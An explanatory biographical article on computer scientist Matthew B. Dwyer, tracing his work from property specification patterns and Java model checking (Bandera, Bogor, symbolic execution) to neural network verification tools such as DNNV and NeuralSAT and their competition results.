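# Matthew B. Dwyer: from software model checking to neural network verification

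## Career, collaborators and the problem he works on

Matthew B. Dwyer is a computer scientist at the University of Virginia who works in software engineering. He studies specification, which means stating exactly what a program must do, and automatic methods for checking that the program does it. For more than two decades he studied ordinary software, much of it concurrent, meaning that several activities run at once and can interfere with one another. Since about 2019 he has focused much of his work on deep neural networks.

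In both parts of his career, Dwyer has studied how to get evidence that a system does what it should. Running the system a few thousand times takes little computation and gives some evidence. A mathematical proof gives much more, but it can require more computation than any machine can perform. Dwyer has worked on both approaches and, from the mid-2000s on, has also done a good deal of work on methods that fall between them.

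### The basic ideas

Evidence has to support a definite claim. A *property*, or specification, is a precise statement of what a program or network must or must not do. For a Java function that returns the absolute value of a 32-bit integer, "the result is never negative" is a property because nobody can reasonably dispute whether a given run satisfied it, while "the function works well" is too vague to be one.

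*Testing* means running a system on chosen inputs to look for failures. Tests can reveal a fault but cannot prove that there is none. A programmer who tries a Java absolute-value function on 5, 0 and −17 gets the correct answers, 5, 0 and 17, and might stop there. But the function fails on exactly one input, −2,147,483,648. Its positive counterpart is too large by one for a 32-bit integer, so Java returns the negative number unchanged. A million random tests have about a 1 in 4,300 chance of including that input.

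*Verification* means proving that a property holds for every input or execution in a stated range. To check a function that computes absolute values, a verifier reasons by cases instead of trying each number. The function returns non-negative inputs unchanged and reverses the sign of negative inputs, but the second case fails for one value. That input is a *counterexample*. *Falsification* means searching for a counterexample without trying to prove that none exists.

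*Model checking* automates verification for systems that pass through a sequence of states. A model checker takes a finite model of the system, explores every state the model can reach, and either confirms that the property holds throughout or produces a step-by-step path to a violation. The method is limited by the number of states, which grows rapidly as processes are added. Ten processes with five local states each have 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and twenty such processes have about 95 trillion. The result is also about the model, so it applies to the program only if the model represents the program faithfully.

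A *deep neural network* (DNN) is a function built from layers of units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies a simple rule to the sum. Training sets the weights from data, so no programmer chooses them. A *ReLU neuron* is a unit that outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With weights 2 and −1 and no constant, inputs of 3 and 1 give a sum of 5, which the neuron outputs unchanged. Inputs of 1 and 4 give −2, so it outputs 0.

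A ReLU neuron is either on or off, and in each mode its behaviour is linear and easy to reason about. But a hundred of them have up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off combinations, about 10³⁰. Dwyer had spent years on a similar problem, the number of states in concurrent programs. Properties are harder to state for networks than for those programs, though. A program that controls a railway gate has a variable for the gate, but a network that detects pedestrians receives only pixels, and no pixel or fixed group of pixels represents "pedestrian".

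### Posts and changes of direction

Dwyer's *Curriculum Vitae* of February 2024 has the fullest account of his posts. He earned a bachelor's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Rochester in 1985, then worked as a senior engineer at Intermetrics in Cambridge, Massachusetts, until August 1990. While working there, he finished a master's degree in computer science at the University of Massachusetts at Boston in 1989 and lectured in that university's computer science department for a year.

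In September 1990 Dwyer moved to the University of Massachusetts at Amherst as a research assistant, and completed his PhD there in 1995 under Lori A. Clarke. His dissertation was *Data Flow Analysis for Verifying Correctness Properties of Distributed Systems*. Data flow analysis tracks facts, such as which events have already happened, along the possible paths through a program's code without running it. This is difficult for distributed systems because their parts run independently and their steps can interleave in a great many orders.

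Kansas State University hired him in August 1995, and there he began working on model checking, which engineers had already used with some success on hardware designs. Corbett, Dwyer and colleagues (2000) wrote in *Bandera* that the main obstacle to applying it to software was constructing a suitable finite-state model, and they presented a toolset that extracts such models from Java source code. NASA provided $458,000 in 1998 for model construction, and the Army Research Office provided $3.1 million for model checking of embedded software between 2001 and 2006.

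He joined the University of Nebraska–Lincoln in July 2004 and chaired its computer science department from July 2013 to June 2018. During these years, exhaustive exploration stopped being the centre of his research, and he published on generating tests, monitoring programs while they run, and reusing the results of an analysis that did not finish. The change is visible in the titles of a 2010 keynote, "Exploiting Partial Success in Applying Automated Formal Methods", and a short paper from the same year with his Nebraska colleague Sebastian Elbaum on relating behaviour and properties "through partial evidence". He went to Stellenbosch University in South Africa on a Fulbright award in 2011 and held the visiting title of Extraordinary Professor there until the end of 2017. His South African connection is related to his work on symbolic execution, which runs a program on symbols standing for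 many inputs at once.

Near the end of his time at Nebraska, Dwyer was moving toward research on autonomous systems. *Matt Dwyer*, a profile from Lero, the Irish software research centre that made him a Parnas Fellow in 2018, describes his current research as support for the validation, verification and adaptation of these systems. This work may have led him to neural networks, which autonomous systems often use to interpret camera images.

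Dwyer joined the University of Virginia in August 2018. He turned to neural networks within a year, though probably not only because of the move. Dong Xu, who later wrote several of the neural network papers with him, had begun a doctorate in 2017, and in January 2019 Dwyer, Elbaum and two co-authors published a method for testing the stability of recommender systems.

### Dating the turn to neural networks

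No grant listed in Dwyer's CV before 2019 has neural networks or machine learning in its title. In July 2019 the National Science Foundation began funding "Rearchitecting Neural Networks for Verification", and eight related awards followed in under five years.

| Start | Funder | Subject | Amount | Co-investigators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | NSF | Rearchitecting networks for verification | $1,250,000 | Elbaum, Qi |
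| Sept. 2020 | NSF | Focusing verification on input distributions | $510,000 | Fletcher, Elbaum |
| Oct. 2021 | NSF | Distribution-aware testing | $498,000 | none |
| Nov. 2021 | Lockheed Martin | Distribution-aware verification and validation | $115,000 | Elbaum |
| Jan. 2022 | NSF | Adversarial examples in natural language | $500,000 | Qi, Ji, Soffa |
| Apr. 2022 | DARPA | Specifications for trustworthy perception | $500,000 | Fletcher |
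| Oct. 2022 | NSF | Hardware, software and algorithms for very large machine learning systems | $3,000,000 | Zhang, Skadron, Campbell, Venkat |
| July 2023 | NSF | Scene-based specification, training and testing of image networks | $1,174,741 | Elbaum |
| Mar. 2024 | Army Research Office | Training networks to conform to scene flow specifications | $600,000 | Elbaum |

The subjects of the awards shift over time. The first award is about making networks easier to verify. By 2020 and 2021 the focus is the *input distribution*, the kinds of input a network was trained for and is expected to receive, as opposed to every input that can be encoded. From 2022 the main subject is specification, and the two latest awards deal with specifications about the objects in a scene and their relations rather than about pixels. Anyone who tries to verify an image network runs into the difficulties in roughly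 this order. A proof over all possible images covers mostly noise, and restricting the proof to realistic images still leaves open what the network ought to do with them.

Dwyer also continued to work on ordinary software. A $1.83 million DARPA contract from 2020 to 2024 concerned automatically generated test evidence for certification. Other papers from this period use neural networks as tools rather than studying them. His dblp bibliography includes work with his student Will Leeson that uses graph neural networks to choose a verification algorithm for a given program.

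### Collaborators and students

Dwyer rarely publishes alone. The IEEE Computer Society gave him an award in 2022, and its accompanying profile, *Matthew Dwyer*, attributes his contributions to "longstanding collaborations with excellent mentors, colleagues, and students".

Clarke, his doctoral adviser, was the first of these collaborators. She and Dwyer built FLAVERS, a static analysis system for concurrent software, with others at Amherst, and were still publishing on the approach in 2004. Dwyer compiled the specification patterns, a catalogue of reusable property templates, in 1998 and 1999 with George Avrunin and James Corbett, who was at the University of Hawaii. Corbett was also the first author of the Bandera paper.

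Dwyer's closest collaborator at Kansas State was John Hatcliff, co-investigator on most of the model checking grants. They worked on Bandera with Robby, a doctoral student with a single name, whom Dwyer co-advised and who graduated in 2004. The three then worked on Bogor, a model checker that users could extend for their own kind of software. Corina Păsăreanu completed her doctorate under Dwyer in 2001. She and Willem Visser, who led the work on the Java PathFinder model checker at NASA, wrote with Dwyer about counterexamples that an over-simplified model produces but that cannot occur in the real program. Dwyer, Păsăreanu and Visser were still working together more than ten years later, on assigning probabilities to the paths through a program.

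Dwyer's collaboration with Elbaum has lasted longest and extends furthest into the neural network work. They held grants together from 2004, published together from 2006, and are now in the same department, according to the University of Virginia faculty list. Elbaum is a co-investigator on five of the nine awards in the table. At Nebraska, Elbaum studied testing and the behaviour of deployed software, and Dwyer's research probably would not have broadened as it did after 2004 without him.

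Three of Dwyer's Virginia students were important to his later work. David Shriver, whom Dwyer and Elbaum advised jointly, finished in 2022 with a thesis on making neural network verification tools more widely applicable. It won the 2023 Outstanding Doctoral Dissertation Award from SIGSOFT, the software engineering group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM). Swaroopa Dola, a co-advised student who finished in 2023, worked with Dwyer and Mary Lou Soffa on generating realistic test inputs. Dong Xu worked on benchmarks for verifiers and on training networks that verifiers can handle.

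Dwyer's main partners on recent verification algorithms are ThanhVu Nguyen and Hai Duong at George Mason University. Nguyen, an associate professor there, is also known for automatic program repair. *GenProg's decade-defining developments in debugging* (George Mason University, 2025) reports his third major retrospective award on that subject. He and Dwyer first published together in 2017, with Visser, on inferring facts that always hold at a given point in a program. By 2023 they were working with Duong and Linhan Li on a verifier for neural networks.

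### Honours and service

Dwyer has received three honours for his career as a whole. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) elected him a Fellow in 2013 "For contributions to specification, testing, analysis, and verification of concurrent software", as quoted on the CSAuthors page *Matthew B. Dwyer*. The ACM made him a Fellow in 2019 "for contributions to the specification and analysis of software", and the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Harlan D. Mills Award in 2022 in the same words as the ACM.

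Several of the paper awards honour work that proved influential years afterwards:

- The Bandera paper won two of them in 2010. ICSE, the International Conference on Software Engineering, named it a most influential paper of the 2000 conference, and ACM SIGSOFT gave it an Impact Paper Award.
- The 1999 specification patterns paper won the SIGSOFT Impact Paper Award in 2021.
- "Probabilistic Symbolic Execution", from 2012, won the retrospective award of ISSTA, the main symposium on software testing and analysis, in 2022, as the University of Virginia announced.

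He also received a Test of Time award in 2018 from the joint ESEC/FSE software engineering conference. ACM SIGSOFT's Distinguished Paper Award goes to new papers, and SIGSOFT lists two of his: a 2006 study of how to evaluate error detection techniques fairly, and a 2016 study, with Eric Rizzi and Elbaum, of KLEE, a widely used symbolic execution tool. His CV lists two more, from ISSTA in 2013 and ICSE in 2023. His retrospective awards are all for work on ordinary programs, because SIGSOFT considers a paper for the Impact Award only after about a decade and his neural network papers are too recent.

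His largest editorial job was as editor-in-chief of *IEEE Transactions on Software Engineering*, from 2014 to 2017 according to his CV, or from 2015 to 2018 according to his IEEE Computer Society profile. The CV is almost certainly right. According to Lero's profile, written while he was still at Nebraska and so no later than July 2018, he had just finished a four-year term, and the IEEE Computer Society's *TSE Editorials* includes a January 2018 editorial by a new editor-in-chief. As editor he helped to establish journal-first publication, under which researchers publish a full paper in a journal and then present it at a conference. This gave authors a reason to write full papers in a field where conferences carry most of the prestige.

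He was programme chair of FSE 2004 and OOPSLA 2012, programme co-chair of ICSE 2008, and general chair of ISSTA 2011 and ICSE 2022. SIGSOFT gave him its Distinguished Service Award in 2019. Since the CV was written, he has co-chaired the awards at ICSE 2024, trained junior reviewers for ICSE 2025, and sat on that conference's panel marking the fiftieth anniversary of the journal he once edited. The Researchr conference profile *Matthew B Dwyer* still lists him at Virginia and includes conference contributions in 2026.

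## Stating properties of programs and checking them automatically

By the late 1990s, model checkers could verify many concurrent designs automatically, but few engineers used them. In *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett said they believed a primary cause was that engineers had difficulty writing properties, because they did not know the notations or the usual ways of working with them. They also acknowledged other obstacles, such as thin evidence that formal methods save money and a shortage of training materials.

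A model checker's user has to write the requirement in the tool's own language, but does not need to understand how the tool searches the states. The language is often linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators for time to ordinary logic. □P means that P holds in every state from now on, and ◇P means that P holds now or in some later state. P U Q, read "P until Q", means that Q holds now or in some later state and that P holds in every state before then. The other symbols are ¬ for "not", ∧ for "and", ∨ for "or" and → for "if … then".

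Dwyer and his co-authors gave the example of an elevator. After somebody calls it to a floor, it may arrive at that floor at most twice before it opens its doors there. In LTL, the requirement becomes:

□((call ∧ ◇open) → ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((¬atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ ((atfloor ∧ ¬open) U (open ∨ (¬atfloor U open))))))))))

LTL has no operator for counting, so the formula describes each stretch of the journey in turn: away from the floor, at it, away, at it again, away. Each stretch needs its own "until" and must allow for the doors opening at that point. Permitting a third arrival would take two more "untils". A misplaced bracket or ¬ produces a different property, which the model checker will check without detecting the mistake.

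### Patterns and scopes

Programmers already had catalogues of "design patterns", which describe recurring solutions to design problems. Dwyer and colleagues proposed a similar catalogue for properties. They guessed that most users need only a small part of what a temporal logic can express, so a short list of common requirements, each with a ready-made formula, would cover most cases. The table lists their eight patterns and how many of the 555 specifications in their survey matched each.

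| Pattern | What it requires | Specifications in the survey |
|---|---|---|
| Absence | P never occurs | 85 |
| Existence | P occurs at least once | 26 |
| Bounded existence | P occurs exactly, at least or at most k times | 1 |
| Universality | P holds throughout | 119 |
| Precedence | P occurs only if S has occurred before it | 26 |
| Response | Whenever P occurs, S occurs afterwards | 245 |
| Precedence chain | One sequence of events occurs only after another sequence | 1 |
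| Response chain | One sequence of events always leads to another sequence | 8 |
| No match | | 44 |

After picking a pattern, the user picks a scope, the part of the run in which the pattern has to hold. There are five scopes: the whole run (global), the part before some event R, the part after some event Q, every stretch between a Q and the next R, and every stretch after a Q until an R. "Between" and "after–until" differ only when no R follows a Q. Suppose a program must not write to a file after closing it and before reopening it. If the program closes the file and never reopens it, the "between" version allows further writes, but the "after–until" version still forbids them.

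Finally, the user looks up the template for that pattern and scope and fills in the names. The catalogue originally had templates for LTL and two other notations, and the researchers who compiled it later added templates for two more notations. The elevator requirement uses the bounded existence pattern, with at most two occurrences, and its scope is between "call" and "open".

A simpler requirement is that a program grants a lock only after a request. (A lock lets one process at a time use a shared resource.) This is precedence with global scope, where S is the request and P is the grant. The template gives:

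◇grant → (¬grant U (request ∧ ¬grant))

A grant may occur only after the run has reached a state with a request and no grant. The run "idle, request, idle, grant" passes because the request comes in the second state and the grant in the fourth. The run "idle, grant, request" fails because the grant comes before any request.

But the run "request, grant, grant" also passes. The formula constrains only the first grant, so one request allows any number of grants. The formula is false if the first request and the first grant occur in the same state, which may be wrong for a system that can answer a request immediately. Dwyer and colleagues noted both points beside the template and pointed to variants, but a user has to read the notes to find them.

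### The survey of 555 specifications

To find out whether real properties fall into so few kinds, Dwyer and two colleagues collected all the specifications they could find. They took them from published papers and student projects from two runs of Dwyer's graduate course, wrote to researchers who had built or used verification tools, and posted requests to mailing lists and newsgroups. They collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources, on subjects from hardware protocols and avionics to databases and user interfaces. They sorted these by hand, and 511, or 92%, matched a pattern. Response, universality and absence made up about 80% of the sample. About 80% of all the specifications had global scope, which is the easiest kind to write.

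The three were generous in counting matches. They included specifications that were logically equivalent to a template, and those whose formula was plainly wrong but whose intended meaning fitted a pattern. Another 49 matched only after they added two variants of response to the catalogue, one that forbids some event between the stimulus and the response and one that requires the response in the very next state. Without those 49, the share of matches falls to 83%.

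More than half of the sample, 304 specifications, came from the authors, their collaborators and their students. This probably matters less than it seems, because the most common patterns came in the same order among the other 251. More awkwardly, this group wrote 139 of its specifications after the catalogue existed, and all 139 matched. Without these, 372 of 416 match, or 89%. A third of these later specifications used a scope other than global, compared with 5% of the group's earlier ones. The catalogue may have helped people state more complicated requirements, but it may also have led them to choose requirements that fit it.

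The Kansas State group later counted over 600 specifications in total, more than 94% of which matched a pattern, according to *Specifying Temporal Patterns* (2001), a documentation page for the group's Bandera toolset.

So the catalogue covers most of the specifications that specialists write. The survey is weaker evidence that difficult notations keep engineers from writing specifications, because it left out those who had given up or never tried. About ten of the formulas were clearly wrong, which suggests that the notations were hard even for people who had studied them. Dwyer and colleagues said that only experiments with human subjects could settle whether patterns make specifications quicker to write or more often correct, and that they had only anecdotes, mostly from Dwyer's teaching.

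### Fine choices inside a template

Anyone who fills in a template accepts the choices built into its formula, as the run with two grants shows. Two of Dwyer's closest collaborators, Avrunin and Clarke, worked on this problem with Rachel Smith and Leon Osterweil. In 2002 they presented PROPEL, a tool that turns these choices into explicit options. For a response property, the user must decide, for example, whether the stimulus must occur at all, whether it may occur again before the response, and whether other events may come in between. PROPEL shows the result both in a restricted form of English and as a small state diagram, so that the user can check one against the other. The drawback is that the user has more questions to answer, whereas the patterns had been appealing partly because there were so few of them.

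In 1999, Marsha Chechik and Dimitrie Păun extended the LTL templates to cover events, which they defined as changes in a variable's value. LTL describes states, but engineers often think in events, such as a process being granted a lock. If the process holds the lock for three steps, "granted" is true in three successive states although only one grant took place.

### From Java source to a model and back

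Checking a property also requires a model of the program. In the late 1990s, engineers mostly built these models by hand. Corbett and colleagues pointed out that this was too expensive for all but the smallest systems and prone to errors that made the results misleading. Their Bandera toolset builds the models automatically.

A bounded buffer is a queue of fixed capacity that some threads fill and others empty. A user might reasonably require that a full buffer eventually stops being full. In Bandera's specification language, the user writes this in structured English as a "leads to" property with global scope, and Bandera translates it into □(Full → ◇¬Full) for a checker that uses LTL. Patterns such as "leads to" are part of the language, and an expert can define new ones for a project's other developers.

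Bandera then works out which statements can affect whether the buffer is full, directly or through other statements, and removes the rest, such as a line that only writes to a log. Bandera's *Program Slicing* explains that this step, called slicing, leaves the model as precise as before because everything relevant to the property remains. Slicing also gives each property its own model, so the model for a property about the log would keep the line removed here.

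What is left may still have far too many states, because a single 32-bit integer has over four billion values. *Tool-Support Program Abstraction* describes how Bandera reduces them by abstracting the data. The user assigns each variable an abstract version that keeps only the information relevant to the property. An integer might keep only its sign, which reduces four billion values to three: negative, zero and positive.

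Bandera next translates the reduced program into the input language of an existing model checker. It does this through its own intermediate language, so supporting another checker requires one new translator and no changes to the slicing or abstraction. Early on, Bandera had complete translators for three checkers, including SPIN, a widely used tool for concurrent systems. If the checker finds a violation, Bandera maps the steps of the counterexample back to lines of the original Java. Otherwise, the programmer would have to work out how a path through an unfamiliar, machine-generated model relates to the code.

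However, abstraction can make the checker report false errors. Suppose a program sets x to 5, subtracts 1, and fails if x is then 0. The program never fails, but a model that keeps only the sign of x starts from "positive", and a positive number minus one may be positive or zero. The model has to allow both, so the checker finds a path to the failure that the real program cannot take. Bandera's *Counter Example Analysis Papers* acknowledges such false results and lists possible remedies, from tests that try to reproduce the counterexample to full symbolic execution.

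Abstractions of this kind only add behaviour, so if a property holds for every run of the abstract model, it holds for every run of the program. Pasareanu, Dwyer and Visser, in *Finding Feasible Counter-examples when Model Checking Abstracted Java Programs* (2001), therefore concentrated on telling real alarms from false ones. They extended NASA's Java PathFinder to look for counterexamples that contain no either-or step like the one above, because the real program can always follow such a path. They also used an abstract counterexample to guide a run of the real program and check whether it could follow the same path. The first method takes little computation but can miss a real error if every path to it includes an either-or step.

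The 2000 paper on Bandera describes its components and how to use them to check a Java program. Fuller experimental evidence, on slicing, came in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Slicing* (2006). Dwyer, Hatcliff and their co-authors ran a wide range of experiments with a new slicer for the next generation of Bandera, and found slicing a valuable way to shrink models of concurrent object-oriented programs. They also described how hard it is to build a slicer that handles full Java and realistic programs.

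### Bogor and symbolic execution

Most existing checkers had input languages designed for protocols or hardware, which made it awkward to represent a Java program's objects and threads. Robby, Dwyer and Hatcliff built Bogor, presented in 2003, so that users could add their own data types and operations to the checker's language and replace its search algorithms. For Java, Bogor can treat two states as the same if they differ only in where objects sit in memory, which reduces the number of states to explore. It became the model checker in the new Bandera. Dwyer, Hatcliff and colleagues also describe materials for teaching with Bogor, including tools built around the Eclipse programming environment, that a number of North American and European institutions had used in graduate courses.

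At Nebraska, Dwyer turned to questions such as what a change to a program does, which do not need a yes-or-no answer about every state. Suzette Person, Dwyer, Elbaum and Păsăreanu introduced differential symbolic execution in 2008. It runs the old and new versions on symbols instead of particular inputs, summarises what each version computes, and uses a solver to check whether the summaries agree. For example, suppose an integer absolute-value function returns x when x ≥ 0 and −x otherwise. If a programmer changes the test to x > 0, the results stay the same, since −0 is 0. If the test becomes x > 1, the versions disagree on exactly one input, 1. The method can use a placeholder for code that both versions share instead of analysing it in full. The old version serves as the specification, so nobody has to write a property, but the method misses any fault that both versions share. An exploratory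 study on the version histories of two Java code bases illustrated the possible benefit but was too small to show how often programmers would see it.

"Probabilistic Symbolic Execution" (2012), by Jaco Geldenhuys, Dwyer and Visser, shows how to calculate how likely a program is to do something. For each path through a program, symbolic execution produces a condition that an input must satisfy to follow that path. They count the inputs that satisfy the condition and divide by the number of all possible inputs. In the Java absolute-value function, the condition for a negative result has one solution among 2³² inputs, so the probability is about 1 in 4.3 billion if every input is equally likely. The count is exact, whereas random testing could only give an estimate. Counting takes a lot of computation, which they reduced significantly by splitting conditions into independent parts and reusing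 earlier counts. The probabilities are only as accurate as the assumption about which inputs the program will receive.

### Machine-written proofs and the 1999 diagnosis

Proofs have since become much faster to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how the company's language model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that such work used to take experts years and that this took a few weeks. The properties came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on large numbers of generated inputs. Apart from assertions that developers had already written into the code, the properties require that the program not crash or misuse memory on any input under 64 MB.

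That requirement is much the same for every program, but a rule about who may hold a lock has to come from someone who knows what the program is for. A language model can now write the formula, so the notation that Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett worried about is less of an obstacle. A person still has to decide what to require and check that the formula expresses it. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, cite a study in which 89.5% of an AI agent's graduate-level formal statements compiled, but only 60.5% expressed what they were supposed to.

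## Proving properties of neural networks

Temporal logic describes the order of events, but a typical neural network computes one output from one input, so its properties have a simpler form. Each property specifies a region of inputs and a condition that the output must meet for every input in that region. A verifier has to prove that the condition holds for the whole region or return a counterexample.

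### A network with two hidden neurons

A very small network shows why this is hard. It has an input x₁ between −2 and 2, an input x₂ between −1 and 1, two hidden ReLU neurons and two outputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

y₁ = h₁ + 1.5, y₂ = h₂

The property is y₁ > y₂. If the outputs are scores for two classes, the network must always choose the first class.

The method that takes the least computation works out a range for each number in turn. h₁ lies between 0 and 2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies between −3 and 3, so h₂ lies between 0 and 3. Therefore y₁ is at least 1.5, y₂ is at most 3, and y₁ − y₂ is at least −1.5. This bound neither proves the property nor supplies a counterexample. It combines the smallest y₁ with the largest y₂, which cannot occur together because y₁ is 1.5 only when x₁ is zero or negative, and y₂ is 3 only when x₁ is 2.

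Splitting the inputs by whether each neuron is on or off gives better bounds.

| Case | h₁ | h₂ | y₁ − y₂ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0 | 0 | at most 1 | 1.5 − h₂ | 0.5 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ < 0 | x₁ | 0 | x₁ + 1.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ ≥ 0 and x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 | x₁ | x₁ + x₂ | 1.5 − x₂ | 0.5 |

Every input falls into one of these cases, so the property holds. When both neurons are on, the verifier has to keep formulas so that x₁ cancels, because ranges alone would give −1.5 again.

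Two neurons have four on-off combinations, but three cases were enough here because when x₁ < 0 the property holds whatever the second neuron does. In a larger network, it may not be possible to combine cases like this, and then n unstable neurons need 2ⁿ cases. A stable neuron needs no split. If x₁ ranged only from 1 to 2, neither neuron's input could be negative, and the last row of the table would be the whole proof. The difficulty therefore depends on the input region as well as the network. Every verification algorithm for such networks has exponential complexity in the worst case, as Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023) note in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, but a good verifier can make that case rare.

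### Stating properties and attacking them

By 2021 researchers had published more than 20 verification algorithms, but most of the tools had their own input formats, and some had properties hard-coded. *DNNV* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) presented a common front end for 13 of these verifiers. The user writes the property once, in a small language based on Python, and supplies the network in a standard file format. DNNV then translates both for the verifier the user chooses.

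DNNV also rewrites networks that a verifier would otherwise reject. Many image networks, for example, include batch normalisation, which rescales the numbers passing between layers. DNNV folds the rescaling into the weights of the layer before it, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged.

Some verifiers accept only *robustness* properties, which require the network to give the same class to every input in a region. For these, DNNV adds a few layers to the end of the network that classify its outputs as "violation" or "no violation". The verifier then checks whether every input in the region gives "no violation". In the worked example, the added layers would compare y₁ with y₂. These rewrites raised the verifiers' support for existing benchmarks from 30% to 74%.

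The same three researchers used this kind of rewriting for falsification in DNNF, also from 2021. Adversarial attacks are search methods that adjust an input step by step until the network's output class changes. They were designed for robustness, but DNNF rewrites other properties as robustness problems so that attacks can search for violations of those too. In the worked example, an attack would try to minimize y₁ − y₂, but it could get no lower than 0.5, at x₂ = 1, and would find no violation. That failure would not prove the property, but when a counterexample exists, an attack can often find it far sooner than a proof search.

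### Learning from failed cases

Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer introduced NeuralSAT in 2023. It adapts its search method from SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values that make a logical formula true. When a SAT solver's chosen values lead to a contradiction, it identifies which choices were responsible and records a *conflict clause* that forbids repeating that combination.

NeuralSAT gives each hidden neuron a true-or-false variable for whether it is on, then searches for a combination of values that would allow a violation. In the worked example, it might first assume that h₁ is off. The bound of 0.5 rules out a violation in that case, so NeuralSAT records that h₁ must be on. It then rules out h₂ being off as well. The only remaining combination has both neurons on, and the bound there is again 0.5, which rules out a violation, so the property holds.

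The clauses save no work in such a small case. But suppose a network has 40 unstable neurons, and NeuralSAT has guessed the settings of a dozen when it reaches a contradiction that depends on only two. The resulting clause excludes that pair of settings everywhere, which removes a quarter of all the combinations. NeuralSAT can also abandon an unproductive order of guesses and restart, keeping its clauses. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts increased the number of problems solved in a hard set by 53%.

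Two papers from 2024 reduced the number of guesses. Each guess narrows the set of inputs still under consideration, so an unstable neuron may become stable partway through. "Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification" (Duong, Xu and colleagues, 2024) added a step that looks for such neurons. According to the NeuralSAT project page, the step first tries the neurons whose bounds are nearest to zero, because a slight tightening may make them stable. "Training for Verification" (Xu, Dwyer and two co-authors, 2024) instead trained networks to have more stable neurons. Only people who control the training can do this, and it produces a different network from the one they would otherwise have had.

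Measuring such gains requires problems that are hard but solvable. GDVB, a benchmark generator that Xu, Shriver, Dwyer and Elbaum published in 2020, systematically varies a network's features, such as the number of layers and the neurons in each. For NeuralSAT, the team started from a network that recognises handwritten digits and generated 38 variants. They paired each with 16 properties, which made 608 problems, then discarded those that existing verifiers could solve within 200 seconds, leaving 90. With parallel search alone, NeuralSAT solved 17 of these within 15 minutes each. Adding the stability step raised this to 38, and restarts raised it to 48. These results are good evidence about NeuralSAT's own components but would be a poor basis for ranking it against the verifiers used for filtering, since the benchmark excludes every problem those verifiers solved within 200 seconds.

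### Competition results

VNN-COMP, an annual competition that began in 2020, gives a fairer comparison. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A correct answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150.

NeuralSAT came fourth of seven in its first year in the competition, as Brix, Bak and colleagues report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*. Its developers blamed bugs that had produced wrong answers. In the corrected 2024 ranking, which Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer reproduce in *NeuralSAT*, it came second with 1113.1 points, behind α,β-CROWN with 1200. The main table in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, by Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), lists it last of eight with no points because the scoring penalised correct answers in an unexpected format.

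It came second again in 2025, this time out of seven. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that it scored 1430.2 points and solved 2,437 problems, while α,β-CROWN scored 1566.9 and solved 2,575. Duong and Nguyen co-wrote that report with developers of several rival tools, among others, but the organisers publish the scoring scripts and the raw results. The next competition was due in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*). The organisers released their last three reports in December, so the full 2026 results may not appear before the end of the year.

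NeuralSAT is more useful to a newcomer than its second place suggests. It runs without adjustment, while the α,β-CROWN team adjusts about ten settings on average for each benchmark. When Duong and colleagues reran the 2024 benchmarks on a later version, NeuralSAT proved 1,296 properties and the tuned α,β-CROWN proved 1,298. With its default settings, α,β-CROWN did much worse on several benchmarks and solved nothing on one about small camera movements indoors. NeuralSAT's developers made this comparison, but anyone can repeat it with the published scripts.

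### When the verifier is wrong

NeuralSAT's 2025 entry also had five answers that were either incorrect or lacked a required counterexample, while the winner had none. A verifier is a large program (NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN are each about 20,000 lines), and a bug can make it report a proof of something false. That is arguably worse than having no verifier, because people will stop looking for the fault. In 2023 the α,β-CROWN team discovered that Marabou, another leading verifier, could rule out violations on problems where counterexamples were expected.

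The organisers now include a benchmark of 100 logical puzzles with known answers, encoded as networks. The benchmark can expose some faulty verifiers but may miss others.

Rounding is a subtler source of error. Computers store most real numbers approximately, even 0.1, and Tsao and Talbot (2026) point out in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the resulting errors can make a verifier less reliable. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but satisfied it on another. When they rescored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth, NeuralSAT still came second. The worked example's margin of 0.5 is larger than any plausible rounding error, but a property that holds by a millionth is much less secure.

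### Proofs that a second program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a claim that a property has been proved is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (2025), from the NeuralSAT project, describes a way for verifiers to output proofs that a much simpler program can check.

The record is a tree of on-off choices. In the worked example, the tree splits first on h₁, and only the "on" branch splits again, on h₂. This gives three ends, which correspond to the three rows of the table above. The checker first confirms that every split has both branches, so a buggy verifier could not leave out the case in which both neurons are on. Then, for each end, it uses a standard optimisation solver to check whether any input meets that case's conditions and also gives y₁ ≤ y₂. If no such input exists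 for any of the three ends, the proof is valid.

The checker does not need information about how the verifier found the tree. It has about 800 lines of code, 600 for the core and 200 for optimisations, and it accepts proofs from both NeuralSAT and α,β-CROWN.

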